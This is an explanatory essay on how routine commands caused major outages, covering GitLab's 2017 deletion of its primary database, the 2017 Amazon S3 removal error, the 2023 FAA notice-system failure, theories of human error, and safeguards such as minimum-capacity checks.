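# Outages caused by the wrong target or an unseen system state, and what they predict for AI agents

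## How a correct command can cause an outage

An outage is a period when a computer service stops working for its users. Some outages start with failed hardware or a flaw in new software. Others start when engineers do routine maintenance that they have done many times without trouble, but do it on the wrong machine, at the wrong time, or without knowing a relevant fact about the system.

Emptying a database's data directory, the folder that holds everything the database stores, is routine work. On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, emptied the directory on one of the company's two database servers. No customer lost anything, because that server held only a copy and the plan was to refill it from the other one. About half an hour later an engineer ran the deletion again, thinking they were on the same server, but they were on the other one. According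 to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), around 300 GB was deleted before the engineer stopped the process, and GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours. Nobody could have told from the deletion command alone which outcome would follow, because the harm also depended on the state of the system.

### Servers, copies and environments

GitLab.com stored its accounts, comments and project records in a database on two servers. The primary received every live change. Software kept an up-to-date copy on the replica, which GitLab calls the secondary, so that staff could switch to it if the primary failed.

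A replica is a poor substitute for a backup because it copies unwanted changes from the primary along with the wanted ones. A backup is a separate copy that doesn't change after it is made, so staff can use it to restore lost data. A snapshot is an image of a whole disk at one moment. It can serve as a backup if necessary, but GitLab took its daily database snapshots to load fresh data into staging.

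Staging is a separate copy of the system for testing, and production is the live system that customers use. GitLab's database contained webhooks, which are instructions to send an automatic message to an outside service when a given event occurs. Customers want these in production, but in staging they could send messages by accident, so GitLab's procedure removed them each time it loaded production data into staging.

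Deployment means putting a new version of a program onto the servers that will run it. Teams often update a few servers at a time, so until they finish, servers with the same job run different versions.

Most of what outsiders know about particular outages comes from postmortems, which are written accounts of the timeline, causes and repairs, usually by the organisation that had the outage. GitLab's postmortem starts with the preparations for a test on staging, traces the causes backwards through repeated "why?" questions, and lists 15 repairs. Such accounts are first-hand, but the organisation at fault decides what to include. The account of the trading firm Knight Capital's failure in 2012 comes instead from the SEC, which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings, which were published in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas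 LLC* (2013).

### Harm as a function of action and state

Let H(*a*, *s*) be the harm that action *a* does when the system is in state *s*. The state is everything about the system at that moment that affects what the action will do, such as its data, its software versions, which server is the primary and whether the backups work. No operator sees all of this. Let *o*(*s*) be the information the operator has in state *s*, such as the text on the screen, the dashboards they have opened and what they remember.

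The stakes of an action *a* are hidden when there are two possible states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, such that

*o*(*s*₁) = *o*(*s*₂), while H(*a*, *s*₁) and H(*a*, *s*₂) differ greatly.

How large a difference must be to count is a matter of judgement. How the definition applies also depends on the person and the moment. An engineer who has just checked the machine's name has a different *o* from a colleague who has not, so one may see stakes that the other misses.

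Suppose an operator is about to empty a data directory and believes they are on the replica. In this example, with invented numbers, there is a 1% chance that they are on the primary and, independently, a 10% chance that the backup is broken. The unit of harm is one hour of lost work.

| State (all figures invented) | Chance | Harm of the deletion | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the replica | 0.990 | 1 | 0.99 |
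| On the primary, backup works | 0.009 | 50 | 0.45 |
| On the primary, backup broken | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10.00 |

The expected harm is the sum of the last column, 11.44 hours, and 10 of those hours come from a state with one chance in a thousand. An operator who feels certain of being on the replica would estimate the harm at one hour. Suppose that checking the server's name takes six minutes, or 0.1 hours, and that an operator who finds the wrong name moves to the right machine. The expected total, including the check, falls to 1.1 hours. If the operator instead checks the backup, repairs it if necessary and never looks at the name, the total is 0.1 + 0.99 + 0.01 × 50, or 1.59 hours, assuming for simplicity that the repair takes no time. Either check alone removes most of the expected harm, because the worst outcome happens only when the operator is on the wrong server and the backup is bad.

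In practice, people usually skip the six-minute check because the possibility of a problem doesn't occur to them, so the check seems a waste of time. They seldom get the arithmetic wrong, and would probably look if they had that one chance in a hundred in mind.

An action also changes the system's state, and so changes how much damage a later action can do. GitLab's first deletion, on the replica, did no damage by itself, but it left no second database to switch to when the primary's data was deleted too.

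### Wrong target, wrong scope, hidden state

In a wrong-target error, the operator performs the intended operation on the wrong machine, environment or item. GitLab's engineer made this error by working on the wrong server.

In a wrong-scope error, the operator carries out the intended operation on more things than intended, or on larger ones. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) reports that in February 2017 an employee working on S3, the file-storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), entered one input to a command incorrectly and removed more servers than intended. The employee had a sound intention and followed an established procedure, but because the input was wrong, this is only loosely a case of a correct command. In the notation above, the employee meant *a* and carried out some other action *a*′.

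In a hidden-state error, the harm depends on a fact about the system that the operator did not know when acting. At Knight Capital, a technician left one of eight servers out of a deployment. When the new trading programme opened on 1 August 2012, seven servers handled customers' orders correctly and the eighth ran old code. Knight routinely sent such orders, and the SEC describes no wrong command that morning that triggered the failure.

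These categories overlap. GitLab's error could also be called a hidden-state error in which the unknown fact was the server's identity. A separate name for wrong-target errors is still useful because the remedies differ. A prominent label on the screen helps someone who is on the wrong server, but not someone who is on the right server and doesn't know what code it runs.

Technicians at nuclear plants had made the wrong-target error decades earlier. Many plants have more than one reactor unit, and each unit has duplicate sets of safety systems called trains, so a technician can easily do the right job on the wrong unit or train. *Human Error in Events Involving Wrong Unit or Wrong Train*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a study that found 27 such events in reports from 1981 to 1983, 19 of them caused by human error during maintenance and testing. Most had little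 effect on safety, either because they were short or because duplicate equipment was available. The study nevertheless classed them as events that could matter a great deal in other circumstances, so H was low only in the states the plants happened to be in. The claim that the events were short looks doubtful, because the NRC told plants in a 1984 notice that in many cases nobody recognised the loss of a safety function for a long time.

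An operator can be unaware of a fact about the system for different reasons. They may never have looked, although one short command would have told them. They may have looked and misread what they saw, often because they expected something else or because the wrong object resembled the right one. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of psychologist James Reason's book *The Human Contribution*, gives the example of train drivers who see a red signal as green because they have always met a green one at that point. As an example of similarity, GitLab's two database servers had names that differed by a single digit. The fact may also not have been displayed anywhere the operator could see. When NRC staff investigated 35 wrong-unit and wrong-train events, they found that inadequate labelling of areas and equipment was among the main causes, along with poor training and poor procedures.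 Telling operators to look harder is reasonable advice if they never looked, but it doesn't help them identify a valve that has no label.

This list leaves out another possibility. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive on highly automated aircraft and similar systems, distinguishes misidentifying a system's state from having difficulty understanding how the system behaves in that state. An operator with the second problem knows *s* but not H, so more on-screen information about the current state would not help.

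### Slips, mistakes and latent failures

Psychologists had names for much of this before cloud services existed. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as the performance of an action that the person did not intend. Norman sorted roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from a personal collection, by where the action went wrong. Some slips happen when a habit takes over, as when someone sets out for the fish shop but drives home instead. Others happen when the intention is too vague to pick out one object, as when someone puts the sugar bowl's lid on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size.

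The most important category here is the mode error, a right action for a state the system is not in. The name comes from text editors that treat typing as text in one mode and as commands in another. Norman mentions an experimental editor in which a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode would destroy the entire manuscript and then the ability to undo the damage. In a mode error, the person intends the act and carries it out properly but has misclassified the situation. Mode errors therefore fit Norman's own definition awkwardly, since in one sense the person did exactly what they intended. Norman's later paper, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, has a more suitable definition, in which the intention was proper but the results did not conform to it.

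Mode errors are also hard to catch in time. Norman argues that to notice a slip, a person needs some sign that what happened differs from what they expected. A typing error shows up on the screen at once, but a deletion on the wrong server can look just like a deletion on the right one until something else reveals the difference.

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, points out that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the system's configuration and a system that responds differently to the same input depending on that configuration. The user is therefore not the only cause, and a designer can work on either factor.

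Reason drew the lines a little differently. The definitions in his 1990 book *Human Error*, reproduced in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course, separate slips and lapses from mistakes. Slips and lapses happen when someone carries out a plan wrongly or forgets part of it, while mistakes happen when the judgement behind the plan is deficient. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives medical examples. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A junior doctor who does not know that patients with kidney disease need a different dose has made a mistake. The misplaced decimal point closely resembles the wrong input at S3. The junior doctor is like someone making a hidden-state error, because the dose would suit most patients but not this one.

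GitLab's deletion fits more than one of these categories. Reason counts misidentifying an object as a slip, so choosing the wrong server was a slip. The decision to delete anything was probably a mistake as well. The engineer suspected that leftover files were stopping the copying program, but GitLab later learned that the program was working normally and silently waiting for the primary.

None of these labels predicts how much damage follows. Reason stresses that the outcome of an error depends largely on circumstances, whatever its psychological origin. Someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassed, but the same sort of slip at a reactor's controls can contribute to a catastrophe. If H varies as much with *s* as the cases above suggest, managers, journalists and lawyers are wrong to assume, as they tend to, that a terrible result must have come from a terrible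 blunder.

*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) addresses how a system gets into a dangerous state in the first place. Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, usually by front-line operators. Latent failures are earlier decisions or actions whose damage appears only after a local trigger, such as an operator's error, a technical fault or an unusual system condition. Reason supports the emphasis on latent failures with an industry analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. The analysis identified 387 root causes and attributed 52% of them to human performance, but Reason estimates that operators initiated only about 8% of all the root causes. That 8% matches the share that the analysts assigned to failure to follow procedures (16% of the 52%), so it may well leave out the operators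 who make hidden-state errors, who follow the procedure but lack some piece of knowledge.

Ten years later, in *Human error*, Reason (2000) used the term latent *conditions* and acknowledged that the decisions behind them were not necessarily mistakes at the time. He also compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but losses occur when holes in many slices briefly line up, much as the 10,000-hour loss in the invented example required both the wrong server and a broken backup.

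In software, the usual dormant hazard is a latent fault, a defect that does no harm until a later event activates it. It changes H for only a few actions, so ordinary work doesn't reveal it. Knight's old code was a latent fault. The technician's omission, a slip or a lapse in Reason's terms, left it in place, and the morning's orders activated it. Reason admitted in 1990 that the concept of latent failures would be of little use if people could identify them only by working backwards from a particular accident. The same objection applies to any collection of famous outages.

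## GitLab, January 2017: deleting the primary database instead of the replica

On the afternoon of 31 January 2017, a GitLab engineer was preparing to test pgpool-II, a program that spreads database queries over several servers. GitLab.com sent all its queries to the primary, and the company hoped to reduce that load. Production data was copied into staging every night at 01:00 UTC, so the staging data was most of a day old. At about 17:20 the engineer took a fresh snapshot by hand and loaded it into staging. GitLab said the only purpose was to make the load test more accurate.

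### From a spam attack to an empty replica

At around 19:00 the load on the database rose so high that many users could not post comments. Spammers were creating large numbers of snippets, short pieces of text or code users share on the site. In its first account of the incident, posted the next day, GitLab (2017) says staff blocked the spammers' IP addresses and removed a user whose account was receiving logins from 47,000 IP addresses.

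Staff learned only later that one of GitLab's own background jobs was adding to the load by deleting a GitLab employee's account and all its data. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and someone had accidentally scheduled the account for removal. GitLab blamed its abuse-report system, which made it too easy to overlook who had been reported. A routine operation had therefore already targeted the wrong account before anyone touched a data directory.

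PostgreSQL, the database program that GitLab uses, writes every change to a log. A replica keeps up by fetching the log from the primary and applying the same changes, while the primary discards old pieces of the log. By about 23:00 the replica had fallen so far behind that the primary had discarded pieces the replica still needed. (GitLab's first account puts the alert an hour earlier, and several other times differ between the two reports.) An archive of the log would have let the replica catch up, but GitLab didn't keep one. Staff therefore had to empty the replica's data directory and rebuild it by hand with pg_basebackup, a program that copies the whole database from the primary.

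An engineer emptied the directory on the replica, db2, and started the copy. After a few tries, pg_basebackup reported that the primary, db1, had no replication connections to spare. Staff raised the limit on db1 from 3 to 32 and restarted PostgreSQL there, but it failed to start because a different setting, the maximum number of ordinary connections, was far too high. Somebody had set it to 8,000 almost a year before, and this latent fault had caused no trouble until the restart, when staff were already dealing with a broken replica. They lowered the setting to 2,000 and the primary came back.

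pg_basebackup no longer complained about connections, but now it printed nothing useful at all, even with its option for detailed messages switched on. An engineer ran it under strace, a tool that records a program's requests to the operating system, and found only that it was waiting for something. By GitLab's first account, frustration was setting in. The engineer who had changed the settings on db1 had said earlier that it was time to sign off, as it was around 23:00 local time, but had stayed on because replication kept failing.

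### The second deletion

At about 23:30 this engineer guessed that the replica's data directory was blocking the copy. According to the first report, the engineer suspected the directory itself, which was empty but still there; according to the second, the suspected cause was files that earlier attempts might have left in it. pg_basebackup normally prints an error when it finds leftover files, which was a reason to doubt the second explanation, but by then the engineer was unsure what the program was doing.

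The engineer ran the deletion, realised within seconds that the machine was db1, and stopped the process, but only about 4.5 GB of around 300 GB remained. Stopping quickly saved little data because the operating system deletes even very large files almost at once, mostly just by erasing its record of where each file is.

Neither report explains how the engineer came to be on db1, but according to the first, the same person had changed settings and restarted the database there shortly before the deletion. Rebuilding a replica involves work on both machines, and their terminal windows look almost identical. The engineer may have typed the command in a window still open on db1, which would be a mode error of the kind Norman described.

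The machine's name was probably on the screen. *Update PS1 across all hosts to more clearly differentiate between hosts*, one of GitLab's repair tasks after the outage, describes the prompt, the text a terminal shows before each command. The prompt showed the username and "db1" in green, then the current folder in blue. Staging machines used the same colours and included their own db1, and the prompt didn't name the environment. GitLab proposed bold red for production, yellow for staging, and a longer name such as "db1.cluster".

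The new prompts help an engineer who has confused staging with production, but db1 and db2 were both production machines. Both prompts would have been red, and "db1.cluster" still differs from "db2.cluster" by only one digit. Including the word "primary" in the prompt would have addressed this error more directly, provided that the prompt was updated whenever the two servers swapped roles.

### What the engineer did not know

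The host's name was the easiest missing fact to find, because the prompt or one short command would have shown it.

The second was that pg_basebackup was working normally. Simon Riggs, a PostgreSQL developer, explained the silence in EnterpriseDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017). Before the copy begins, the primary has to write its recent changes to disk, a step called a checkpoint. By default it does this slowly to avoid overloading the disks, and pg_basebackup waits without printing anything, typically for about four minutes. One GitLab production engineer knew about the wait and put it at up to ten minutes, but wasn't around at the time. Neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's manual mentioned the wait clearly.

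An engineer who knew about the checkpoint would have waited a few minutes and deleted nothing, whereas one who knew only which host they were on would still have deleted the replica's directory unnecessarily.

PostgreSQL's developers treated pg_basebackup's lack of output as a problem for them to fix. The day after GitLab published its full report, Banck proposed a patch on their mailing list (*gitlab post-mortem*, 2017), and the project adopted it that month. pg_basebackup now prints a message about the checkpoint when the user asks for detailed output, and the manual explains the step more clearly (Hagander, *Clarify the role of checkpoint*). On 1 February, Riggs had suggested that GitLab probably never needed to restart replication, because a replica 4 GB behind is sometimes normal. GitLab had not yet explained that the primary had already discarded the pieces of log that the replica needed.

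The third fact, that the replica was already empty, was less clearly hidden. Staff had emptied it themselves, and the engineer apparently knew the directory was empty. But the fact mattered only if the command ran on db1. Anyone who believed they were on db2 had no reason to dwell on it, because deleting an empty directory does no harm.

Nobody at GitLab knew what state the backups were in until engineers looked for one to restore.

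### Why the backups did not exist

A daily job ran pg_dump, a program that writes a database's contents to a file, and uploaded the file to Amazon S3. GitLab traced the job's failure to a series of steps, none of which looks alarming alone.

GitLab distributes its software as a bundle called Omnibus, which at the time contained both PostgreSQL 9.2 and 9.6 so that customers could choose when to upgrade. Omnibus looks in the database's data directory for a file that records the version number. If the file shows 9.6, Omnibus runs the 9.6 programs. Otherwise, it runs the 9.2 programs.

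GitLab ran the backup job on an application server, which runs the website's code and holds no database. The server had no data directory and therefore no version file, so Omnibus chose pg_dump 9.2. The database ran PostgreSQL 9.6, which counted as a different major version under the numbering used at the time, so pg_dump 9.2 stopped with an error instead of producing a backup.

The job did send an email each time it failed. GitLab used DMARC, a standard that lets the owner of an internet domain ask mail servers to reject messages they cannot verify as coming from that domain. Nobody had set it up for mail from scheduled jobs, so the receiving server rejected the warnings. An automatic clean-up was also removing backups after a set time, and it may have removed the last good ones, as a member of staff suspected that night. The engineers found the storage area on S3 empty.

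The fallback version, the version check, the mail filter and the clean-up each worked roughly as intended, so an engineer who inspected any one of them might have found nothing to fix. Restoring a backup and checking the result would have tested the whole backup process, but nobody at GitLab did this regularly because nobody was responsible for it. In the notation of the earlier definition, a state with good backups and a state with none produced the same *o*, an inbox without warnings.

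GitLab.com ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which offers disk snapshots. GitLab used these for its file servers but not for its database servers. This was partly because it assumed that its other backups were sufficient, although one of them didn't work, and partly because restoring a snapshot could take days (one restore had taken over a week).

The failures at GitLab depended on one another, which made the real case worse than the invented example in the previous section, where the wrong server and the bad backup were independent. The missing log archive made the manual rebuild necessary and also prevented GitLab from restoring the database to the minute before the deletion. Staff also empty a replica's data directory mostly when the replica has already failed, which is when the primary holds the only current copy. Multiplying the separate failure rates of a replica, a backup and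 an operator therefore underestimates the chance that all three fail together.

### A snapshot taken for another purpose

On the night of the outage, GitLab wrote that "out of five backup/replication techniques deployed none are working reliably or set up". This was a little harsh, because the snapshots that fed staging, the only copies of the database it had left, had worked as intended.

| Copy of the database | Condition after the second deletion | Work lost by restoring from it |
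|---|---|---|
| Replica (db2) | Emptied on purpose that evening | Could not be used |
| Daily pg_dump backup | None existed | Up to 24 hours, had it worked |
| Daily Azure disk snapshot | Not switched on for database servers | Up to 24 hours, had it been on |
| Automatic snapshot for staging | Available | Almost 24 hours |
| Manual snapshot from 17:20 | Available because of the pgpool-II test | About 6 hours |

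GitLab restored the database from the 17:20 snapshot. It estimated that it had lost at least 5,000 projects, at least 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts. Code repositories and wikis survived because GitLab stores them separately from the database. GitLab later used the repositories to restore the lost projects in a basic form, without their issues or merge requests (proposed changes to a project's code).

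Working pg_dump backups might not have saved any more data, because they ran once a day and the latest could easily have been older than the manual snapshot. With the backups broken, the deletion could have done far more damage, but the engineer happened to have taken that snapshot for a load test six hours earlier. Had the engineer put the test off for a day, the same command would have destroyed almost four times as much work. Whether the deletion could be reversed depended on that earlier snapshot, though reversibility is often treated as a property of the action itself.

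GitLab kept staging on slow disks to save money, so copying the snapshot's data back to production took around 18 hours, nearly all of the outage. The staging copy also lacked its webhooks, so staff built a second database from the same snapshot, skipped the step that removes them, and transferred the webhooks from there. They also moved the database's internal counters forward by 100,000 so that new items could not receive IDs that lost items had already used.

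### Recovery instead of prohibition

Most of GitLab's proposed fixes concerned recovery. The company planned hourly instead of daily snapshots, monitoring to detect missing backups, automated tests that restore backups, and a named owner for data durability. It also planned better replication instructions and clearer shell prompts.

GitLab chose not to stop engineers from running dangerous commands. It argued, for example, that replacing rm, the standard command for deleting files, with a safer version would protect against somebody using it to delete an important directory, but not against disk corruption or the many other ways of losing data. Its ideal was an environment in which people can make mistakes and recover quickly with little or no harm, which requires them to practise recovery regularly.

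An incident in October 2018 supports the argument. A user deleted a label, a tag for sorting work, from GitLab's own main project, which also deleted the label's links to issues and merge requests. Restrictions on engineers' commands would not have prevented this, because the user deleted the label through the ordinary website. But by then GitLab had a delayed replica, which applies the primary's changes eight hours late. GitLab's *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019) describes how staff paused the replica before it reached the deletion, moved it forward to just before that point, and copied the label and its links back into production. The recovery took 90 minutes. Fetching a full backup would have taken about five hours, and staff would then have had to replay the log. The method depends on somebody noticing the loss within eight hours.

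Riggs drew a different lesson from the outage. He wrote that companies normally manage replication with scripts, and that a test in the script checking that the target is a replica would have caught the error. This is narrower than banning rm, because the test stops the operation only on a server with the wrong role. GitLab's objection still applies, because the test covers only one of many paths to data loss. But the test takes almost no work to add, and it would have worked that night, whereas the recovery tools GitLab was relying on did not. After its S3 outage four weeks later, AWS made the opposite choice to GitLab's and changed its tool to block the dangerous command.

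GitLab's argument is a good reason to put recovery first, but a weaker reason to do without checks, partly because restoring a backup cannot undo some effects, such as a message that a webhook sent by accident. Recovery systems can also have unseen faults, as the empty storage area showed, so a company can rely on them only to the extent shown by its last successful test.

GitLab's current instructions for rebuilding a replica, *Adding a PostgreSQL replica*, make deleting the old data safer without forbidding it. The operator renames the old data directory and deletes it only once the new replica is running and has caught up. Renaming the primary's directory by mistake would still be disruptive, but somebody could rename it back. The operator also runs pg_basebackup with a fast checkpoint, which shortens the silent wait. The procedure still depends on the operator being on the right machine.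 A line at the top states that all commands are for the replica unless the text says otherwise.

The backups have changed more. GitLab's staff handbook page *Database* describes hourly disk snapshots and a continuous archive of the log, which together let staff restore the database to any moment in the past 14 days. GitLab aims to complete a full recovery within eight hours. It also restores its main databases automatically every day, checks the results with queries, and runs a disaster recovery drill every quarter. The daily restore is probably the most useful of these to an operator about to delete something, because the operator can check whether a restore worked in the past day or so instead of assuming the backups are good.

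### The US aviation-notice outage of January 2023

Six years after GitLab's outage, a deletion during similar work on a primary database and its copy led to a halt in departures across the United States. Pilots depend on Notices to Air Missions (NOTAMs), which warn them of closed runways, faulty equipment and restricted airspace. The system that distributes the notices became unreliable late on 10 January 2023, and the next morning the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, stopped all departures from about 7:15 to 9:07. On 19 January the FAA (2023) said its preliminary review had found that contractors unintentionally deleted files while correcting the synchronisation between the live primary database and a backup. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired a hearing on the failure, said it had led to more than 1,300 cancelled flights and 9,500 delayed ones. The system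 had three backup databases, but Billy Nolen, the FAA's acting head, told the hearing that deletions on the primary passed to the backups too. Cantwell (2023), in *Opening Statement* and the questions that followed it, objected that this was not true redundancy. Fox Business' *FAA tells lawmakers it made several changes* quotes a letter in which Nolen said that attempts to restore the files contributed to the outage. The FAA has since introduced a one-hour delay before changes reach one of the backups. This is the same idea as GitLab's delayed replica, but it leaves much less time to notice a problem. Nolen (2023), in *Written Statement Of Billy Nolen*, told the Senate that the FAA also now requires more than one person to be present for work on the database. The FAA did not say whether the contractors had mistaken one database for the other or had chosen the wrong files on the right one,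 so the case resembles GitLab's in its circumstances and its failed backups, but perhaps not in the error itself.

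## Amazon S3, February 2017: removing more servers than intended

On 28 February 2017, four weeks after GitLab's outage, an AWS employee ran a routine command to remove a few servers from service and removed more than intended. S3 stopped working throughout US-EAST-1, AWS's group of data centres in Northern Virginia, and took more than four hours to recover fully.

### How S3 finds a file

S3 stores files of any kind, called objects. A customer's program sends a PUT request to store an object, GET to fetch it, LIST to see what is stored and DELETE to remove an object. According to AWS's *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what's next* (2026), the service now holds more than 500 trillion objects and handles over 200 million requests per second.

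In *Building and operating a pretty big storage system called S3*, Warfield (2023), an engineer who works on S3, divides the service into four broad parts: a front end that receives requests, a namespace service, a fleet of machines full of hard disks, and another fleet for background work such as copying data. Each part contains many smaller services, hundreds in all, which typically have their own teams and servers.

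The outage involved two subsystems. The index subsystem records what every object in the region is and where it is stored. Without it, S3 can't find the data, even though the data may be intact on the disks, so all four kinds of request fail. The placement subsystem chooses where to put new objects, so only PUT requests need it. It can't work properly without the index, so after both fail, customers can read their files again before they can save new ones.

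### The removal and the recovery

The S3 team was investigating why the billing system was running slowly. At 9:37 Pacific time, an authorised team member followed an established written procedure and ran a command to remove a small number of servers from a subsystem that billing used. One input was wrong, so the command removed a larger set of servers, including some that supported the index and placement subsystems. Both subsystems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 could not serve requests while they restarted.

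ThousandEyes' *AWS S3 outage likely caused by internal network issue* (2017) reports a complete outage from 9:40 to 12:36, measured from outside AWS. The company wrongly guessed that an internal network issue was the cause. According to AWS, enough of the index was running at 12:26 to begin answering GET, LIST and DELETE requests, which were back to normal at 13:18. The placement subsystem could start recovering only once the index worked, and PUT requests returned to normal at 13:54. Other AWS services that store data in S3 had also failed, including the one that starts new virtual servers, and some needed longer to clear their backlogs.

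The outage disrupted Slack, Trello, Quora and parts of Apple's iCloud. Cyence, a cyber-risk start-up, estimated that it cost S&P 500 companies $150 million, according to NPR's *Amazon and the 150 million typo* (2017).

### What AWS has said about the wrong input

One of the command's inputs was wrong, so this was not a correct command run on the wrong target. AWS has not said which input it was or how many servers the command removed.

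AWS's summary says only that one of the command's inputs "was entered incorrectly". King (2017), in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*, called the error "a simple typo with massive repercussions". The Next Web's *How a single typo brought the web to its knees* (2017) reported that the employee had entered a larger number than intended. NPR also used the word "typo", but pointed out that AWS had not explained what the employee mistyped. AWS's wording could also describe an employee who accurately typed a value they wrongly believed to be correct. Reason calls that kind of error a mistake and a typing error a slip, and rereading the command before pressing Enter helps mainly with slips.

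The Next Web's version also fits the rest of the summary a little awkwardly. Someone who asked to remove too many billing servers would normally remove only billing servers, unless the subsystems shared machines. A wrong name or group would more easily explain why the set included index and placement servers, and the error would then be partly a wrong-target error. AWS's wording allows either reading. The best reason to call it a wrong-scope error is AWS's statement that the set was larger than intended.

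### Why the removal was so costly

The wrong input removed the servers, but S3 was down for hours because restarting the two subsystems and checking that the index was still accurate took longer than AWS expected. Neither subsystem had been fully restarted in AWS's larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously in that time. AWS designs S3's subsystems to lose significant capacity with little or no effect on customers, and its staff had been removing and replacing servers since S3 launched in 2006. That record was good evidence about removals that left a subsystem running, but not about a full restart.

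An employee who reread the command might have spotted the wrong input, but the command didn't show that the servers supported two other subsystems, that losing them would force a full restart, or that the restart would take hours. AWS presumably had records of which subsystems each server supported, so the employee or the tool could have checked them. But nobody, including more experienced colleagues, knew how long a restart would take at S3's new size, because nobody had done one.

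Like GitLab with its backups, AWS depended on a restart procedure for S3 that it had not recently tried at full scale. To address this, AWS decided to divide the index further into cells, small partitions that a team can restart and test one at a time. A failure in one cell also affects fewer customers. The S3 team had planned this work for later in 2017 but began it immediately after the outage.

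### The status dashboard

AWS publishes a dashboard that shows customers whether each service is working. For the first two hours of the outage, until 11:37, staff couldn't update the status of individual services because the console for doing so relied on S3. They posted a banner on the dashboard and used Twitter instead. Fortune (2017) quoted AWS's message that the dashboard was "not changing color" because of the S3 problem. Customers who looked only at the coloured icons saw the same thing as on an ordinary day, which is the condition *o*(*s*₁) = *o*(*s*₂) from the earlier definition. Down Detector, an independent site for looking up outages, also had trouble.

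AWS changed the console to run across several regions, but it had trouble updating the dashboard again in later outages, for different reasons. In November 2020 Kinesis, a service for processing streams of data, failed in the same region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) explains that the tool for updating the dashboard relied on a sign-in service, which in turn relied on Kinesis. AWS had a backup tool with few dependencies, which worked, but updates were late because the tool was more manual and less familiar to support staff. In December 2021, network congestion stopped the dashboard's tools from switching to their standby region, and staff could not update the dashboard properly until 8:22, about 50 minutes after the trouble began (AWS, 2021). The 2017 repair dealt with only one dependency. To remove the others in advance, somebody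 would have had to trace everything the dashboard's tools relied on, directly and indirectly, and keep that list current as AWS changed its services.

### The minimum-capacity check and the rate limit

AWS made two changes to the removal tool. The tool now refuses to remove capacity if that would take any subsystem below its minimum required level, and it removes capacity more slowly. AWS hasn't published the code, but a simple version could work like this:

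1. Find every subsystem that the selected servers support.
2. For each subsystem *i*, let *n*ᵢ be the number of servers now running, *r*ᵢ the number the request would remove, and *m*ᵢ the minimum. If *n*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ < *m*ᵢ for any subsystem, refuse the whole request.
3. Otherwise, remove the servers in small batches with a pause between them, and repeat the check on what remains before each batch.

Suppose an employee wants to remove four billing servers, but a wrong input adds 150 index servers and 60 placement servers to the request.

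| Subsystem (all figures invented) | Running | Minimum | Left after intended removal | Left after mistaken removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 40 | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| Index | 500 | 400 | 500 | 350 |
| Placement | 200 | 150 | 200 | 140 |

The tool allows the intended removal and blocks the mistaken one, which would leave the index 50 servers short and placement 10 short. A check on only the billing subsystem, which the employee had in mind, would have allowed both. The tool's check doesn't depend on what the employee meant or which input was wrong, so it works equally well against a typing error and a misunderstanding.

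It also uses information about the system that isn't in the command. A request to remove 80 index servers passes when 500 are running, because 420 would remain. If 30 are already out for repair, the same request would leave 390, so the tool would reject it.

The rate limit reduces the damage from mistakes that pass the check. A mistaken request for 90 index servers would leave 410, so the tool would carry it out. At two servers a minute, the removal would take 45 minutes, and if somebody noticed and stopped it after ten minutes, the tool would have removed only 20. But if the index runs normally until it suddenly fails, there is nothing to notice, and a slow removal only postpones the failure. A strict limit also delays legitimate work, such as urgently removing a large batch of faulty machines.

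The repeated check matters when two people work at once. If each asks to remove 60 index servers, either request alone would leave 440, but together they would leave 380. A tool that checks each request only at the start may approve both, whereas one that checks before every batch can stop at 400. (An out-of-date check of this general kind contributed to the DynamoDB outage of 2025.)

GitLab had put recovery ahead of restrictions on commands. AWS did some of each, and its restriction hinders operators little because ordinary removals still go through. It is hard to tell from outside whether the restriction has prevented another outage. As of July 2026, AWS's list of the summaries it publishes after major failures contained no S3 disruption after 2017. But it also contained none between April 2011, when the list begins, and 2017, so the nine years without one are weak evidence that the restriction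 was the reason.

### Errors that the check misses

The check can't detect whether the servers are the right ones. If the employee in the example removed four index servers instead of four billing servers, 496 would remain and the tool would allow it. This would usually do no harm beyond leaving the billing problem unsolved, and the check is designed to allow such errors.

A wrong minimum is more dangerous. If traffic has grown until the index needs 450 servers, a tool still set to the old minimum of 400 will allow a removal that overloads the index. Somebody has to update the minimum as the service grows, and S3's growth was one of the reasons its restart took so long.

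Operators can also bypass the tool. Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines, has a public version of the same rule. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* gives the example of an application with three running copies and a minimum of two. After an administrator empties one machine for maintenance, two copies remain, and an attempt to empty a second machine has to wait until a replacement copy is running. But the rule applies only when administrators use tools that check it, and deleting copies directly bypasses it.

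An automatic check may also rely on the wrong evidence. In a case Google describes, engineers had left the first disk in each machine of a large storage cluster unused to make the cluster faster. A year later, a program for setting up new machines took an unused first disk to mean that a machine held no data, and wiped the whole cluster. This check had presumably worked well on machines with the usual arrangement of disks. Google had other live copies of the data.

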